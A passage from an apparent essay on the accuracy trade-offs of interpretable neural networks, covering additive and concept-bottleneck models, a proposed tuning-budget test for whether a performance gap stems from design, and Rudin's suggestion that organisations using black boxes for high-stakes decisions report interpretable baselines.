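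Other disadvantages will remain however much anyone spends. An unrestricted network can compute anything an additive model can, so with unlimited data and perfect training, the additive model could at best match it. An additive model can't capture the joint effect of longitude and latitude without a term for the pair. A fixed list of concepts will leave out information that helps predict the next word. Weight-sparse models will probably also still need some extra computation.

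Real projects have limited data, though, and a restriction can help when data is scarce. The texture network did best when it had few images, and concept bottlenecks matched ordinary networks on knee X-rays. An explainable design could perform as well as an opaque one, or even better, for a hospital with 500 scans, but it is more likely to perform worse for a company that trains on most of the internet.

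Researchers could test whether an explainable network trails because of its design or because it has had too little tuning by giving both designs the same number of tuning runs and increasing that number in steps. If the explainable network trails by six points after ten runs each, three points after 100 and one point after 1,000, most of the original gap probably came from too little tuning. If it still trails by six points after 1,000 runs, the design is the more likely cause. The same test works for data and compute, as long as the range is much wider than in Guide Labs' paired runs.

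Companies have little reason to pay for such comparisons when their opaque models already sell. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The organisation would then have to try them, and others could criticise a careless attempt. This requirement seems cheap and sensible for decisions based on tabular data, but it would be harder to apply to language models because nobody has yet built an interpretable alternative good enough to serve as the comparison.
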